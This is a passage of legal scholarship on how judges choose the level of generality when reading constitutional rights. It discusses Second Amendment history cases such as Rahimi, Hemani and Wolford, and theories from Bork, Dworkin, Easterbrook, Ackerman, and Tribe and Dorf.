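Since *Bruen*, judges in gun cases have routinely had to answer such questions. If the Second Amendment's words cover what a person wants to do, the government must show that its restriction fits the nation's tradition of firearm regulation. It usually does so by pointing to older laws that are "relevantly similar" in how and why they burdened the right. An older law need not be a "historical twin" of the modern one.

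*United States v. Rahimi* (2024) showed how much depends on the closeness of the match. Police connected Zackey Rahimi to a series of shootings, searched his home and found a rifle and a pistol. The Houston Law Review's *United States v. Rahimi* recounts that he admitted having them despite a domestic violence order that forbade it. He pleaded guilty under a federal law that disarms people subject to such orders, then argued on appeal that the law was unconstitutional.

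The Fifth Circuit agreed with him. At the founding, a magistrate could make a man who threatened his wife post a bond, called a surety, which he lost if he broke the peace, but he could keep his guns. Other old laws punished people for going armed in a way that terrified the public, sometimes by taking their weapons. The court thought these laws concerned riots and threats to society. It found no close match for the modern law.

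The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts read the two kinds of old law together and drew from them the principle that government may disarm a person who poses "a clear threat of physical violence to another". The modern law was consistent with that principle even though no founding-era legislature had passed anything like it.

The old laws fit other principles too. The table below shows where four of these principles would probably lead in *Rahimi* and in a later case, *United States v. Hemani*, in which the government prosecuted a man for owning a gun while regularly using marijuana.

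| What the old laws are taken to allow | Disarming Rahimi | Disarming Hemani for marijuana use alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specific restrictions they imposed | No | No |
| Disarming people who clearly threaten violence | Yes | No |
| Disarming people who are not "responsible" | Yes | Probably |
| Any measure that protects the public | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four principles give the same answer about Rahimi, so his case could not show which of them was right.

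The government had argued for the "responsible" version. Roberts rejected it because the word was vague and because the Court's earlier cases had not established such a rule. *Rahimi as Class Essay* (2024) disputes the first reason, arguing that "responsible" has a reasonably clear core meaning, but one that covers more than Roberts would accept. If so, the Court rejected a level of generality partly because of what that level would permit. Roberts's other reason came from precedent rather than the founding-era laws.

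Justice Amy Coney Barrett addressed the choice of level most directly, concluding that historical regulations "reveal a principle, not a mold." She thought requiring a close match would bind modern legislatures to eighteenth-century policy choices and assume that early legislatures had used all the power they had, a "use it or lose it" view of lawmaking. This is essentially Tribe and Dorf's point about minimum wages, now made by an originalist justice.

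She also warned against stating a principle so generally that it waters down the right, and acknowledged that reasonable people may disagree about how broad a principle should be. She wrote that the Court in *Rahimi* had settled on "just the right level of generality", but she did not offer a test another judge could use to confirm this.

Other justices disagreed about how much the method could settle. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that when precedent is absent and the text is vague, judges must rely on either history or policy, and he defended using history. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the test left lower courts without clear guidance. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had written *Bruen*, dissented because he found no historical law that justified the modern one, and the surety laws had let people keep their guns. He and Roberts considered the same old laws but disagreed about how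 closely a new law had to resemble them.

### Two decisions in June 2026

The Supreme Court applied the test twice more in June 2026. In *United States v. Hemani*, all nine justices ruled for Hemani, who had told agents that he used marijuana about every other day. The government compared him to the "habitual drunkards" whom early laws allowed officials to jail, commit to asylums or require to post bonds.

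Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, looked at whom those laws covered. An Arkansas statute defined a habitual drunkard as someone "incapable of conducting" his own affairs, and a Connecticut law referred to people who had lost the power of self-control. Drinking regularly was not enough to make someone a habitual drunkard. John Adams had hard cider with breakfast, and in 1829 the secretary of war estimated that three-quarters of the nation's laborers drank at least four ounces of spirits a day. The laws also had aims other than preventing violence, such as making vagrants work and protecting families from ruin. Officials usually had to hold some kind of proceeding before taking away a person's liberty, whereas the modern ban applied automatically.

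History is most useful here because anyone can check how the old statutes defined a drunkard, whatever they think about guns or marijuana. Those definitions count heavily against the government's broad description. Jackson joined Gorsuch's opinion even though she called *Bruen* unworkable. The agreement is only moderate evidence for the method, because the government took the extreme position that it did not have to show how much marijuana Hemani used or how it affected him.

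Gorsuch concluded in the opinion that one kind of surety law protected the community from scandal, while the government said that such laws dealt with people likely to misbehave in the future, including by misusing guns. *Reading Laws, Not Minds* (2026), an essay about the Court's search for old purposes, calls the choice between these two purposes a closer question than the Court suggested.

A week later the Supreme Court divided six to three in *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026). Hawaii had banned people with carry permits from taking guns onto private property open to the public, such as shops and gas stations, unless the owner expressly agreed. The state relied on colonial laws against carrying guns on other people's land. A Pennsylvania law of 1721, for example, made it illegal to "carry any gun or hunt" on another person's enclosed land without permission.

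Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, thought the "obvious aim" of such laws was to prevent the harms of unauthorized hunting. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, said they aimed to prevent the dangers that an armed person can cause on someone else's property. Hawaii's law serves Kagan's version of the purpose but not Alito's. The preamble to the Pennsylvania law mentions people "carrying Guns, and presuming to hunt", so each side can cite it. Even Barrett, who joined the majority, noted that an anti-poaching law could serve a broader purpose.

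The majority and Hawaii also disagreed about whose tradition mattered. Hawaii pointed to its own history, including King Kamehameha III's 1833 ban on deadly weapons. The majority answered that the Second Amendment means the same thing in every state, so local customs could not change it. That is a reasonable view of a national constitution, but a judge has to adopt it before looking at the historical evidence.

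Hawaii also cited a Louisiana law of 1865, part of the Black Codes that southern states used to control people newly freed from slavery. Alito called the law a "tainted artifact" and said it was neither widespread nor widely accepted. He also noted that the Republicans who drafted the Fourteenth Amendment understood how much Black people needed guns for protection. Jackson replied that if history matters, judges must examine all of it. She thought the majority was choosing its evidence, though she did not argue that courts must follow the Black Codes. The majority had good moral and historical reasons to disregard the law, but the moral reason depends on a judgment about which parts of the past deserve authority. Tribe and Dorf said that an appeal to tradition requires this kind of judgment.

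Alito conceded that the test "undeniably necessitates an exercise of judgment." Lower courts have exercised that judgment differently in cases about the federal law that bars people convicted of felonies from owning guns. The Eighth Circuit upheld the ban for a nonviolent drug offender because history showed that legislatures could disarm certain groups. The Third Circuit thought that description of the history was far too general and ruled for a man who had lied to obtain food stamps.

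### Claims about the past as claims about values

Siegel argues in *The Levels-of-Generality Game* that such disagreements are to be expected. She calls many appeals to the past in constitutional argument "constitutional memory", meaning stories people tell about the nation's history to express what it stands for and what it should do next. In the 2023 case on race-conscious university admissions, for example, the majority described *Brown* as a commitment to ending all racial distinctions by government, while the dissenters emphasized the inequality that remained after *Brown*. Both sides cited facts about the past, but chose ones that supported different ideas of equality.

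Siegel writes that before judges reach a historical conclusion, they decide whether to rely on the distant past at all, which period to study, which evidence represents the tradition and how generally to describe it. A count of state abortion laws in 1868, which the Court used in *Dobbs*, depends on all four decisions. She points out that the same kind of count would have defeated the right of interracial couples to marry.

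Siegel's best evidence concerns judges who use different levels of generality within one case. They read "Arms" in the Second Amendment broadly enough to include modern rifles unknown in 1791. Some of them then require a modern gun law to closely resemble a founding-era one, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Rahimi*. She adds that the founders' muzzle-loading guns were of little use in a sudden domestic attack, so early legislatures had little reason to disarm abusive husbands. As with minimum wages, the absence of a law is weak evidence of what lawmakers thought they had the power to do.

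She also quotes the originalist Nelson Lund on an exception in *Bruen*. The Court struck down licensing systems that give officials broad discretion but approved those that require officials to issue a permit to anyone who qualifies. According to Lund, the first law of the approved kind apparently dates from 1961, decades after states adopted discretionary licensing. He could not see how the Court's historical test would favor the newer tradition over the older one.

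Siegel concludes that historical argument conceals value judgments more than it constrains them, and that this makes it harder for the public to hold judges to account. That seems right about the choice of period and level of generality, but less convincing about narrower findings, such as what "habitual drunkard" meant in early statutes. A judge may have wanted to find that meaning, but others can still check it against the statutes.

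Many originalist scholars no longer promise to eliminate judicial discretion, as William Baude acknowledges in a passage that Siegel quotes. They argue instead that judges should follow the original law because it is still the law. This may be a good reason to study history, but it doesn't show that history supplies a neutral level of generality.

The justices rely more on a comparison with the interest balancing that their approach replaced, in which judges weighed the government's reasons against the burden on gun owners. The majority in *Wolford* called its own inquiry "far more disciplined." That claim is hard to assess. By the majority's own account, lower courts using interest balancing had rejected nearly all Second Amendment claims, so their decisions were fairly predictable. The majority objected that those decisions were wrong. Since *Bruen*, courts have divided over questions such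 as the ban on gun ownership by felons.

*Reading Laws, Not Minds* proposes that judges ask a more exact, factual question about history. They would use sources such as newspapers to find out what an ordinary person at the time would have understood the law's purpose to be, rather than what legislators privately wanted. The essay predicts that the answer will be fairly broad, because ordinary people do not read statutes in fine detail. But it also says that "public safety" cannot be allowed to justify every law, because then "the right dissolves." An ordinary person in 1791 might well have described many gun laws as public safety measures, so the essay's limit on how broadly a purpose can be described comes from a view about how strong the right should be.

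### Whether the level came before the result

Historical evidence can establish what laws existed, how many states had them, whom they covered and whether anyone objected. It can also rule out some descriptions, as it did in *Hemani*. It can't show which community's practice should count, what the absence of a law means or when judges should condemn an old practice. It often leaves several plausible descriptions of a law's purpose, as in *Wolford*, and a judge who already knows the facts can see what result each would produce.

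Readers can't observe a judge's motives, but they can check whether the judge stated the principle before the dispute arose. Barrett stated hers as an appeals judge in *Kanter v. Barr* (2019), where she concluded from history that legislatures may disarm dangerous people but not everyone with a felony conviction. She would therefore have ruled for a man convicted of mail fraud. Five years later, much the same principle counted against Rahimi. This doesn't prove that she chose it neutrally in 2019, but she did not invent it to decide his case.

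As with the wording of a clause, a reader can also restate the description one step broader or narrower and see whether the answer changes. In a free-speech case from the term that began in October 2025, Colorado defended limits on what licensed practitioners could say by citing traditions of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice. According to Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases, those traditions did not support the law at either the general or the specific level. If that is right, nobody could have rigged the result by choosing between the two. In *Wolford*, moving from "preventing poaching" to "preventing armed people from causing harm on others' land" reverses the answer, so the choice needs more of a defense than the word "obvious".

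The judge's reasons for rejecting the neighboring levels also help show whether history decided the choice. Gorsuch rejected "people who regularly use intoxicants" largely because the old statutes defined drunkards more narrowly. A judge who rejects a broader principle because it would let the government disarm too many people is relying on a view of how many is too many, which may be sound but does not come from the old laws.

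## Using purpose, structure or a default rule to set the level

When old laws fit several descriptions, an interpreter can ask what a provision is for and describe it at the level of generality that serves that aim. In *Unenumerated Rights*, Dworkin (1992) gives the example of an ordinance that bans guns, knives and explosives from hand luggage on aircraft. Airport officials also stop a passenger who is carrying tear gas, which isn't on the list, because they reason that the obvious aim is to keep out weapons that hijackers could use. They use that aim to read the three listed items as a broader category.

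### Aims at several levels

The officials also have to describe the ordinance's aim, and they can do that narrowly or broadly. If the aim is to prevent hijackings, the ordinance covers tear gas but not a large battery that might catch fire. If the aim is to keep passengers safe, it covers the battery too. Both aims are sensible, and preventing hijackings is one way of keeping passengers safe. To decide how broadly to read the ordinance, the officials therefore have to decide how broadly to state its purpose, as did the justices who disagreed about colonial hunting laws in *Wolford*.

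Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, objects to the whole procedure. *The Limits of Textualism*, a commentary on one of his pension rulings, quotes his complaint that it amounts to "boosting the level of generality—switching from rules to results". He thinks most legislation is a compromise. Perhaps some members of the council wanted to ban every weapon but lacked the votes and settled for three kinds. An official who then adds tear gas gives those members something they could not get passed. This objection is good where lawmakers wrote a detailed list, but it has less force against a phrase like "equal protection", whose drafters chose not to write one.

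A purpose can sometimes settle the level. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and Bork, who was an antitrust scholar before he turned to constitutional law, took its purpose to be maximizing consumer welfare. According to Harrison, this appealed to Bork because judges with a single quantity to maximize may disagree about the economics, but they can agree that there is one right answer and look for it without consulting their moral views. But Bork arrived at that purpose partly because he thought courts had to find one they could pursue without making value judgments. A judge who believed that Congress also wanted to protect small firms from large ones would have to weigh the two aims, and economics provides no way to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

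Constitutional rights seldom serve a single measurable purpose. In 1971 Bork derived freedom of speech from the needs of representative government and concluded that it protected only explicitly political speech. If the right also exists to help people develop their own minds, it protects novels and scientific papers too.

Agreement on the general aim may not settle the level either. In *Ollman v. Evans* (1984), a Marxist professor sued two newspaper columnists for libel over a remark about his standing in his profession. Bork, by then an appeals judge, voted for the columnists, arguing that judges must work out how the framers' values apply to a world the framers did not know. Scalia, who sat on the same court and shared much of Bork's outlook, dissented.

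### What counts as the framers' intention

An interpreter might try to fix the purpose by asking what the framers intended. Tribe and Dorf quote Dworkin's reply, from a 1985 book, that the important question is "what should count as that intention," not whether the framers' intention should count. A member of Congress who voted for the Fourteenth Amendment in 1866 may have intended to guarantee equality, to protect freed slaves from hostile state laws, and to leave separate schools alone. If separate schools are unequal, these intentions conflict, and a judge has to decide which to follow.

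Dworkin distinguishes what people mean to say from what they expect to follow from saying it. Like the originalists who look for public meaning, he sets the expectations aside. He argues that the framers used abstract words in the normal abstract way, and so told governments to live up to the soundest conception of equality, even if it differed from the framers' own. On his view, judges have to work out what that ideal requires.

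However, people sometimes use a broad phrase to name an existing body of rules rather than to state an ideal. Harrison notes that "the freedom of speech" could refer to the law of the time, including a rule that government may punish seditious libel (roughly, published attacks on the government) as long as truth is a defense and the accused gets a jury trial. That would also be a normal way to use the phrase. A judge would need historical evidence about each phrase to know which use its authors had in mind, and Dworkin's appeal to common sense about abstract words cannot replace that evidence.

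Even with that evidence, a judge needs a reason for caring about the framers' intentions, and the reason affects which intentions count. If intentions matter because the framers enacted a text, then what they meant to say should count. If intentions matter because the public consented to certain consequences, the expected consequences should count more. Tribe and Dorf conclude that nobody can choose between such answers without a political theory that the text does not contain.

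Dworkin accepts that his reading requires judges to answer questions of political morality that philosophers have debated for centuries, and that giving unelected judges this much power seems "unfair, even frightening". McConnell, in *The Importance of Humility in Judicial Review*, objects that judges would then decide cases on their own views about political morality. Dworkin answers that this is the Constitution Americans have, and that people who want judges to do less are asking for a different one. That answer depends on his claim that the great clauses state ideals, which is the point in dispute.

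Dworkin makes a better case against the common suspicion that the right to privacy lies further from the text than other rights. He compares three arguments, which derive a right to burn the flag from freedom of speech, a right against sex discrimination from equal protection, and a right to abortion from due process. None of these rights follows from the meaning of the words, the way a ban on pistols follows from a ban on guns. Dworkin thinks abortion looks more remote partly because lawyers happened to name an intermediate step, "privacy". They could just as well have named a "right of symbolic protest" between free speech and flag burning. He is right that a name proves nothing, but he goes too far when he calls the metaphor of distance meaningless, because an argument with more disputed steps gives a judge more chances to go wrong.

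### Reasoning from structure

In structural reasoning, an interpreter infers what the Constitution's provisions presuppose from how they fit together. Tribe and Dorf give the example of the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. If property were only what the legislature currently says is yours, the government could never take any, because the legislature could declare that it was no longer yours. The clause makes sense only if people can own things in a way that doesn't depend entirely on legislation.

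*Katz v. United States* (1967) shows a court using structure to move to a more general description. Federal agents had listened electronically to a man's calls from a glass telephone booth. Under earlier decisions, there was no search unless officials physically intruded on a protected place. Tribe, who was a law clerk at the Court at the time, recalls the case in Tribe, Easterbrook and colleagues (2009), *The Invisible Constitution and the Rule of Law*, the record of a panel discussion. By his account, the Court connected the Fourth Amendment's limit on searches with the First Amendment's protection of speech, since people who fear that the government is listening will say less on the telephone. The Court then protected the privacy that people can justifiably expect, whether or not officials physically intrude.

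Applying the word "justifiably" requires a value judgment, because judges have to decide what people are entitled to expect. Tribe points out that if judges only reported what people do expect, the government could abolish the right by putting up billboards announcing that it was listening.

Judges of different politics infer unwritten principles from the Constitution and criticize one another for doing so. In 1997 the Court held that Congress could not order local police to run background checks on gun buyers. No clause forbids such an order, and the majority relied on principles it considered implicit in the Constitution. Tribe calls the liberal dissenters' complaint hypocritical, because liberals had found limits on government control of personal life in much the same way. He thinks conservatives are also hypocritical when they object that the Constitution never mentions birth control.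 In *Liberating Abstraction*, Ackerman (1992) similarly criticizes Scalia for dismissing Justice Douglas's inference of a right to privacy from several amendments while inferring a strict separation of powers from the first three articles. The Constitution has no separation-of-powers clause. James Madison proposed one in 1789, but the Senate did not adopt it.

### Bork's democratic default

Bork based the default rule for breaking ties under his "fairly support" formula on the Constitution's structure. The Constitution creates a government of elected representatives, so under his rule a judge who is unsure how broadly to read a limit on that government should choose the narrower reading.

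Bork applied the rule to the Equal Protection Clause, but he also relied on a consideration that conflicted with it. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Court had allowed separate facilities for black and white people if they were equal. Bork objected that judges who followed *Plessy* had to decide that physical inequality mattered but the insult of separation did not, a kind of choice he thought judges should not make. A flat ban on racial discrimination spared them that choice, so he adopted this more general principle and defended *Brown*. When he considered sexual orientation in 1986, he did not adopt a still more general principle. He wrote that a judge who had found a principle of racial equality had no guidance about anything more general and had to accept the legislature's choice "where the Constitution is silent".

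Bork's reason for moving up does not explain why he stopped. A ban on discrimination by race or sexual orientation would be as clear as a ban on discrimination by race alone, and would spare judges as many awkward choices. He stopped because of the democratic default. Yet if he had relied on the default alone, he would have had some reason to keep *Plessy*, since elected legislatures had chosen segregation. (Many southern states also kept most black citizens from voting, so a judge would first have to decide whether those laws counted as a democratic choice.)

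Harrison asks why a judge should not reverse Bork's rule and read a clause at a level of generality no lower than the materials support. Bork's preference makes sense only if overriding a legislature is undesirable in itself, and he cited no particular passage of the Constitution to show that it is, apparently because he thought the point too obvious to need one.

To test the inference, Harrison imagines two people designing a constitution. One puts democracy first and limits it only where necessary. The other distrusts democracy and would like more limits, but knows they are hard to draft well. Both could reasonably write the U.S. Constitution, with its strong legislatures and fairly short list of rights. But in a doubtful case, the first would want a judge to leave the legislature alone, while the second would be glad for the judge to extend the limits as later generations came to understand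 them better.

Federal judges' life tenure, for example, fits two different theories offered in the panel discussion that included Tribe. Easterbrook infers from it that judges need narrow rules, much as a football league that cannot fire its referees must make sure that the rules are clear and that someone else controls them. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, infers that the Constitution is meant to provide a check on majorities, which are not always wise or tolerant.

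A cautious judge could rely only on principles that every reasonable designer must have held. Harrison doubts that many principles would qualify, and doubts even more that "democracy is the rule and limits are the exception" is one of them. He allows that Bork may have been right, since two other leading scholars, Alexander Bickel and John Hart Ely, started from the same premise. But their agreement does not show that the text requires that premise.

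Bork might have replied that when the structure is ambiguous, judges should prefer the reading that keeps their own values out of the decision. Harrison shows that this reply is circular. Bork wanted to keep judges' values out because he thought the Constitution was fundamentally democratic, which is the claim the reply is meant to support. Avoiding the circularity would require defending judicial restraint on other grounds, such as predictability.

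### Why the judges' choice should prevail

Easterbrook (1992), in *Abstraction and Authority*, asks a different question. Suppose a judge has good reasons for reading a right broadly. What entitles that reading to prevail over the legislature's? He summed up the argument in an interview, How Appealing's *20 Questions for Circuit Judge Frank H. Easterbrook* (2004), where he said that judges must explain both why their views are sound and "why on debatable issues only the judges' views count." His reasoning, as he has restated it over the years, runs roughly as follows:

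1. Courts may refuse to apply a statute because the Constitution is a higher law. This was the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803).
2. That reasoning works only if the Constitution has a meaning that judges can find and apply as law.
3. Where the right level of generality is open to debate, judges have opinions about it but no higher law to apply.
4. The decision of the elected branches therefore stands.

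This argument is stronger than Bork's because it starts from the justification for judicial review and does not need a theory about what the framers valued most. Nor does it depend on a simple view of language, since Easterbrook says that people who lecture others about "plain meaning" are playing word games. Easterbrook (1996), in *Alternatives to Originalism?*, accepts that the framers deliberately wrote many clauses at a high level of abstraction. He thinks a classroom or a legislature may use such clauses in all sorts of ways, but a judge who wants to veto a law needs more certainty.

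The problem is the word "debatable", which can't cover every question on which informed people disagree. Easterbrook calls two early decisions that upheld segregated education, *Berea College v. Kentucky* (1908) and *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), both wrong and "wicked". The second was unanimous. If respectable disagreement were enough to make an issue debatable, a judge in 1927 would have had to let segregation stand. So Easterbrook must mean that a judge may disregard some views as mistaken. But deciding which views are mistaken may, in a contested case, require the judgment about equality that his argument was supposed to leave to legislatures.

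A judge could avoid this by upholding any law that a single reasonable lawyer would defend. That test would be fairly mechanical, but it would leave very few rights in contested cases.

Dworkin also objects to theorists who would narrow the Constitution to fit their idea of democracy. He argues that there are many conceptions of democracy, and that the American one is whatever the Constitution, on its best interpretation, sets up. Anyone who reads the Constitution narrowly for the sake of democracy has therefore assumed the answer. This objection counts more against Bork than against Easterbrook, who argues from what judges need in order to overrule a statute. But Easterbrook also assumes that doubt should favor the statute. A judge who upholds a law despite serious doubts may be sending someone to prison under it, so this assumption needs a defense too.

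### Broad powers and narrow rights

Ackerman accuses judges like Easterbrook of applying their caution selectively. He argues that courts read the Constitution's grants of government power at a very high level of generality and worry about abstraction only when they interpret individual rights.

Ackerman's main example is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Congress had used its power to regulate commerce "among the several States" to limit how much wheat farmers could grow. Filburn grew a small amount above his quota for use on his own farm. Justice Robert Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Congress could reach even wheat that never left the farm. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, so "home-grown wheat in this sense competes with wheat in commerce." Ackerman says that on this reasoning nearly every significant human activity is commerce. He contrasts the decision with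 Madison's last official act as president, in 1817, which was to veto a bill to pay for roads and canals. Madison did not think the power to regulate commerce extended to building them.

Ackerman then asks what would happen if judges read rights in the same way. Congress regulates air pollution under the commerce power, although nobody wrote that power with ecology in mind. He thinks the step from "property", which the Constitution protects by name, to "privacy" is shorter than the step from commerce to ecology, because property and privacy both involve a right to keep other people out. If judges read property that broadly, it would have protected Michael Hardwick in his bedroom. Ackerman also notes that Easterbrook had read a right broadly himself. In 1985 Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography that portrayed women as subordinate. He began his analysis with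 Jackson's statement, from a 1943 case about children who refused to salute the flag, that no official may prescribe what is "orthodox" in matters of opinion.

Easterbrook replied in 1992 that broad federal power dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), not from the 1930s. In that case the Court upheld Congress's creation of a national bank because the Constitution allows Congress to pass laws "necessary and proper" to carry out its other powers. Ackerman answers that Chief Justice John Marshall was more cautious than this suggests, since he warned that the Court would step in if Congress used its powers as a pretext.

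Easterbrook made a better reply in 1996. Marshall had observed that "necessary" comes in degrees, from useful to indispensable, and he left the choice among them to Congress. Easterbrook added that the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to choose its means but has no clause establishing judicial review. On this view, he treats powers and rights consistently, because he resolves doubt about both in favor of elected officials, which makes powers broad and rights narrow. That is the explanation Ackerman asked for, though it will persuade only someone who already accepts resolving doubt that way.

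Consistency also doesn't favor Ackerman's broad rights, because a judge could be equally consistent by reading both powers and rights narrowly, as Madison might have preferred. Ackerman rules out the narrow reading with the historical argument that voters in the 1930s approved a lasting expansion of federal power without giving up the Bill of Rights. His theory lets the public change the Constitution without formally amending it, an idea many lawyers reject.

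The democratic default also doesn't settle whether a judge in a commerce power case should respect the nation's democratic choice or a state's. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court relied on *Wickard* to uphold a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew at home for medical use, although California's voters had approved such use in 1996.

### A default from the Ninth Amendment

Tribe and Dorf use the Ninth Amendment, which Goldberg had cited in *Griswold*, to support the opposite default. They take its rule against using the list of rights to "deny or disparage" other rights as a reason to generalize from the listed ones unless there is a reason not to. This shifts the burden from the person claiming a right, who must justify the broader description under Bork's approach, to the government, which must justify the narrower one.

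The Ninth Amendment is a natural place to look for a rule about the level of generality, because it is an instruction about how to read the rest of the Constitution. Bork told the Senate in 1987 that he could no more apply it than he could read words hidden under an ink blot. Tribe replies that judges may not erase a provision because they find it hard to understand, which seems right. But he also says that no set of instructions for reading a document can be complete, because a reader can always ask how to read the instructions.

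People have read the Ninth Amendment in several ways. Some think it addresses Madison's worry that if the Constitution listed certain rights, officials might infer that the federal government had power over everything else. On that reading, the amendment limits federal power and gives no guidance on how broadly to describe a right. It might even count against *Wickard v. Filburn*.

Even on a reading friendlier to Tribe and Dorf, the words support less than their default requires. Under that reading, a judge may not reject a right merely because it is missing from the list, but need not presume that it exists. Similarly, an employer with a policy against rejecting applicants for lacking a degree has not promised to hire everyone without one.

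A presumption in favor of generalizing also gives little help when both sides claim rights. Easterbrook remarks that every right for one person is a limitation on another. In *Michael H.*, a judge could generalize Michael's claim into a right of parents to know their children, or Gerald's into a right of married couples to raise a family without interference. The presumption supports both claims, so the judge would have to look for a "reason not to" generalize one of them, and would again have to compare fatherhood with marriage.

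### How neutral each default is

The two defaults differ mainly in who benefits from doubt, so it is useful to compare them on the three senses of neutrality.

| | Narrower reading in doubtful cases (Bork) | Broader reading in doubtful cases (Tribe and Dorf) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral in application | Yes, if judges also use it against gun owners, churches and opponents of affirmative action | Yes, if judges also use it for employers and property owners |
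| Neutral in derivation | Only if something other than the judge's values settles what counts as doubt | Only if something other than the judge's values settles what counts as a reason not to generalize |
| Neutral in justification | No, because it ranks elected government above limits on it | No, because it ranks individual liberty above majority decisions |

The first row is the easiest to check, since a reader can look for cases in which a judge's default hurt the side that judge might be expected to favor. This test is hard for both camps to meet. A judge who generalizes rights whenever there is doubt needs a reason not to revive *Lochner*, because freedom of contract also has roots in the text. Ackerman admits that *Lochner* was a plausible interpretation in 1905, but he thinks the voters of the 1930s rejected it as applied to the marketplace.

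Even a lower-court judge ordered to follow a default rule needs to be told clearly when it applies. If the judge decides how much doubt is enough for the default to apply, they can reach either result while sincerely following the rule.

Tribe and Dorf can cite a sentence of the Constitution to justify their default, as Bork could not, but the Ninth Amendment only rules out one argument against unlisted rights. The rest of the default depends on how much one values the liberties it would protect. If the amendment plainly required judges to generalize, people who disagreed about liberty could still accept the default because they accept the Constitution.

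Harrison's discussion of legal doctrine suggests a more candid way to argue about the choice, which is to acknowledge that picking a general rule also means picking which kind of mistake to risk. Criminal courts demand strong proof because many people would rather free ten guilty defendants than convict one innocent one, though someone else might accept freeing only five. Courts using a narrow default will sometimes deny people a right the Constitution gives them, while courts using a broad one will sometimes strike down a law that voters were entitled to have.

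A defender of the narrow default can argue that its mistakes are easier to repair. A legislature can protect by ordinary statute what a court has refused to protect, but undoing a right that a court has wrongly recognized takes a constitutional amendment or an overruling by the Court. This is a serious argument, but it depends on the people who lost in court having some influence in the legislature. After *Bowers*, Georgia's legislature left the sodomy law in place for twelve years, until the state supreme court struck it down in 1998.

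## Using the reasons given in earlier decisions to set the level

Tribe and Dorf thought judges could narrow the choice of level by reading earlier decisions for their reasons as well as their results, and did not conclude that judges may choose any level they like. For example, many descriptions of the right in Griswold v. Connecticut fit the result, but fewer also fit Justice Douglas's reasons for it.

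### Harlan's continuum

Tribe and Dorf start from Justice John Marshall Harlan's dissent in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), an earlier challenge to the Connecticut law that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Griswold*. Several married people and Dr. Buxton, later a defendant in *Griswold*, sued before anyone had prosecuted them. The Court dismissed the suit, largely because the state hardly ever enforced the law. Harlan thought that nobody should have to depend on a prosecutor's "whim", and he explained why the law was unconstitutional.

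Harlan wrote that the "liberty" in the Fourteenth Amendment is "not a series of isolated points", such as free speech and the right to bear arms, but "a rational continuum". A judge can therefore ask what connects the points. Only the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private houses, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches, expressly protect the privacy of the home. Harlan reasoned that these amendments protect houses for the sake of the life people lead inside. A law under which married couples might have to answer questions in court about their sexual relations threatens that life, even if no officer enters the bedroom.

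Tribe and Dorf call this interpolation and extrapolation, meaning filling the gaps between listed rights and reasoning beyond them. They imagine a government that conspires with television networks to broadcast subliminal messages just before an election, urging viewers to keep the administration in office. No clause of the Constitution mentions such messages. But freedom of speech and freedom of religion make little sense unless people can form their own thoughts, so a judge can infer a broader freedom of thought.

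Tribe and Dorf propose that judges connect earlier decisions in the same way they connect clauses of the Constitution. They also want any inferred right to have some link to the constitutional text, as a check on judges' preferences. Justice Harlan was less attached to the rights listed there. In his separate opinion in *Griswold*, he objected to any suggestion that a law violates due process only if it offends the letter or "penumbra" of the Bill of Rights.

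Harlan's own continuum would not have protected Michael Hardwick. He wrote that the state could punish adultery, homosexuality, fornication and incest, even when practiced in private. In his view, the state could forbid sex outside marriage, but once it had recognized a marriage, it could not use the criminal law to police the details of the couple's intimacy. Tribe and Dorf acknowledge this in a footnote and answer that they can apply his method faithfully and reach a different conclusion.

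That answer is fair, but it weakens the case for using the method to fix the level. Harlan connected the protected points through marriage, while Tribe and Dorf connected them through control over intimate associations. Part of the difference is that Tribe and Dorf could rely on later decisions such as *Eisenstadt*, which protected unmarried people. Harlan did not promise more precision than this, and wrote that no formula could replace "judgment and restraint".

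### From reasons to a level

Put together from different parts of the article, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Read the earlier opinions to find the concerns that actually moved the judges.
2. Sort the facts of those cases into ones that were essential to the reasoning and ones that were not.
3. Describe the right at a level that fits those concerns, without referring to the new claim.
4. Only then ask whether the new claim falls within the description.
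5. Reject any description that fits the results of the earlier cases but ignores their rationales.

The order of the steps is meant as a safeguard, because a lawyer who starts from the new claim can always devise a description that covers it or just misses it. Tribe and Dorf want judges to ask whether a description is genuine or "a mere concoction for litigational purposes", a phrase from Tribe's 1978 treatise. They think judges can often recognize a concocted description because it fails the last step, which rules out the exception-barring they criticized in the peyote case. Their model is Justice Brennan's dissent in *Michael H.*, in which he first argued that earlier decisions supported a right of parenthood and only then placed Michael's claim within it.

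### Would *Griswold* have protected abortion?

To illustrate the method, Tribe and Dorf imagine a law professor whose students have not yet read *Roe*. The professor asks whether *Griswold* would have come out the other way if it had concerned abortion instead of contraception.

Some students would say that the reasoning in *Griswold* depended on conception not having occurred. Justice Douglas relied on the Third and Fourth Amendments, which protect the home, and asked whether anyone would let the police search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptives. People use contraceptives at home, but women generally have abortions in a hospital or clinic. Charles Fried made a similar argument in 1989, when he argued an abortion case in the Supreme Court for the federal government. He read *Griswold* as establishing a right against violent state intrusion into the details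 of marital intimacy, which did not include a right to end a pregnancy.

Other students would say that Douglas was mainly concerned with the marriage relationship. He objected to the "destructive impact" of Connecticut's law on husbands and wives. A ban on abortion could do as much damage to a couple who did not want a child, so on this reading, whether conception had already occurred was not essential.

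Tribe and Dorf concede that there may be no correct answer, and claim only that the opinion gives the students something to argue about. Nearly everyone would list the intimacy of the act as essential, and the students can argue about less obvious facts by pointing to what Douglas wrote. A student who asked whether *Griswold* would have come out differently if it had been about driving without a seatbelt would have changed the subject. In Tribe and Dorf's comparison, we can imagine Richard Nixon losing the 1968 election, but if we try to imagine him as a moose, we are no longer thinking about Nixon.

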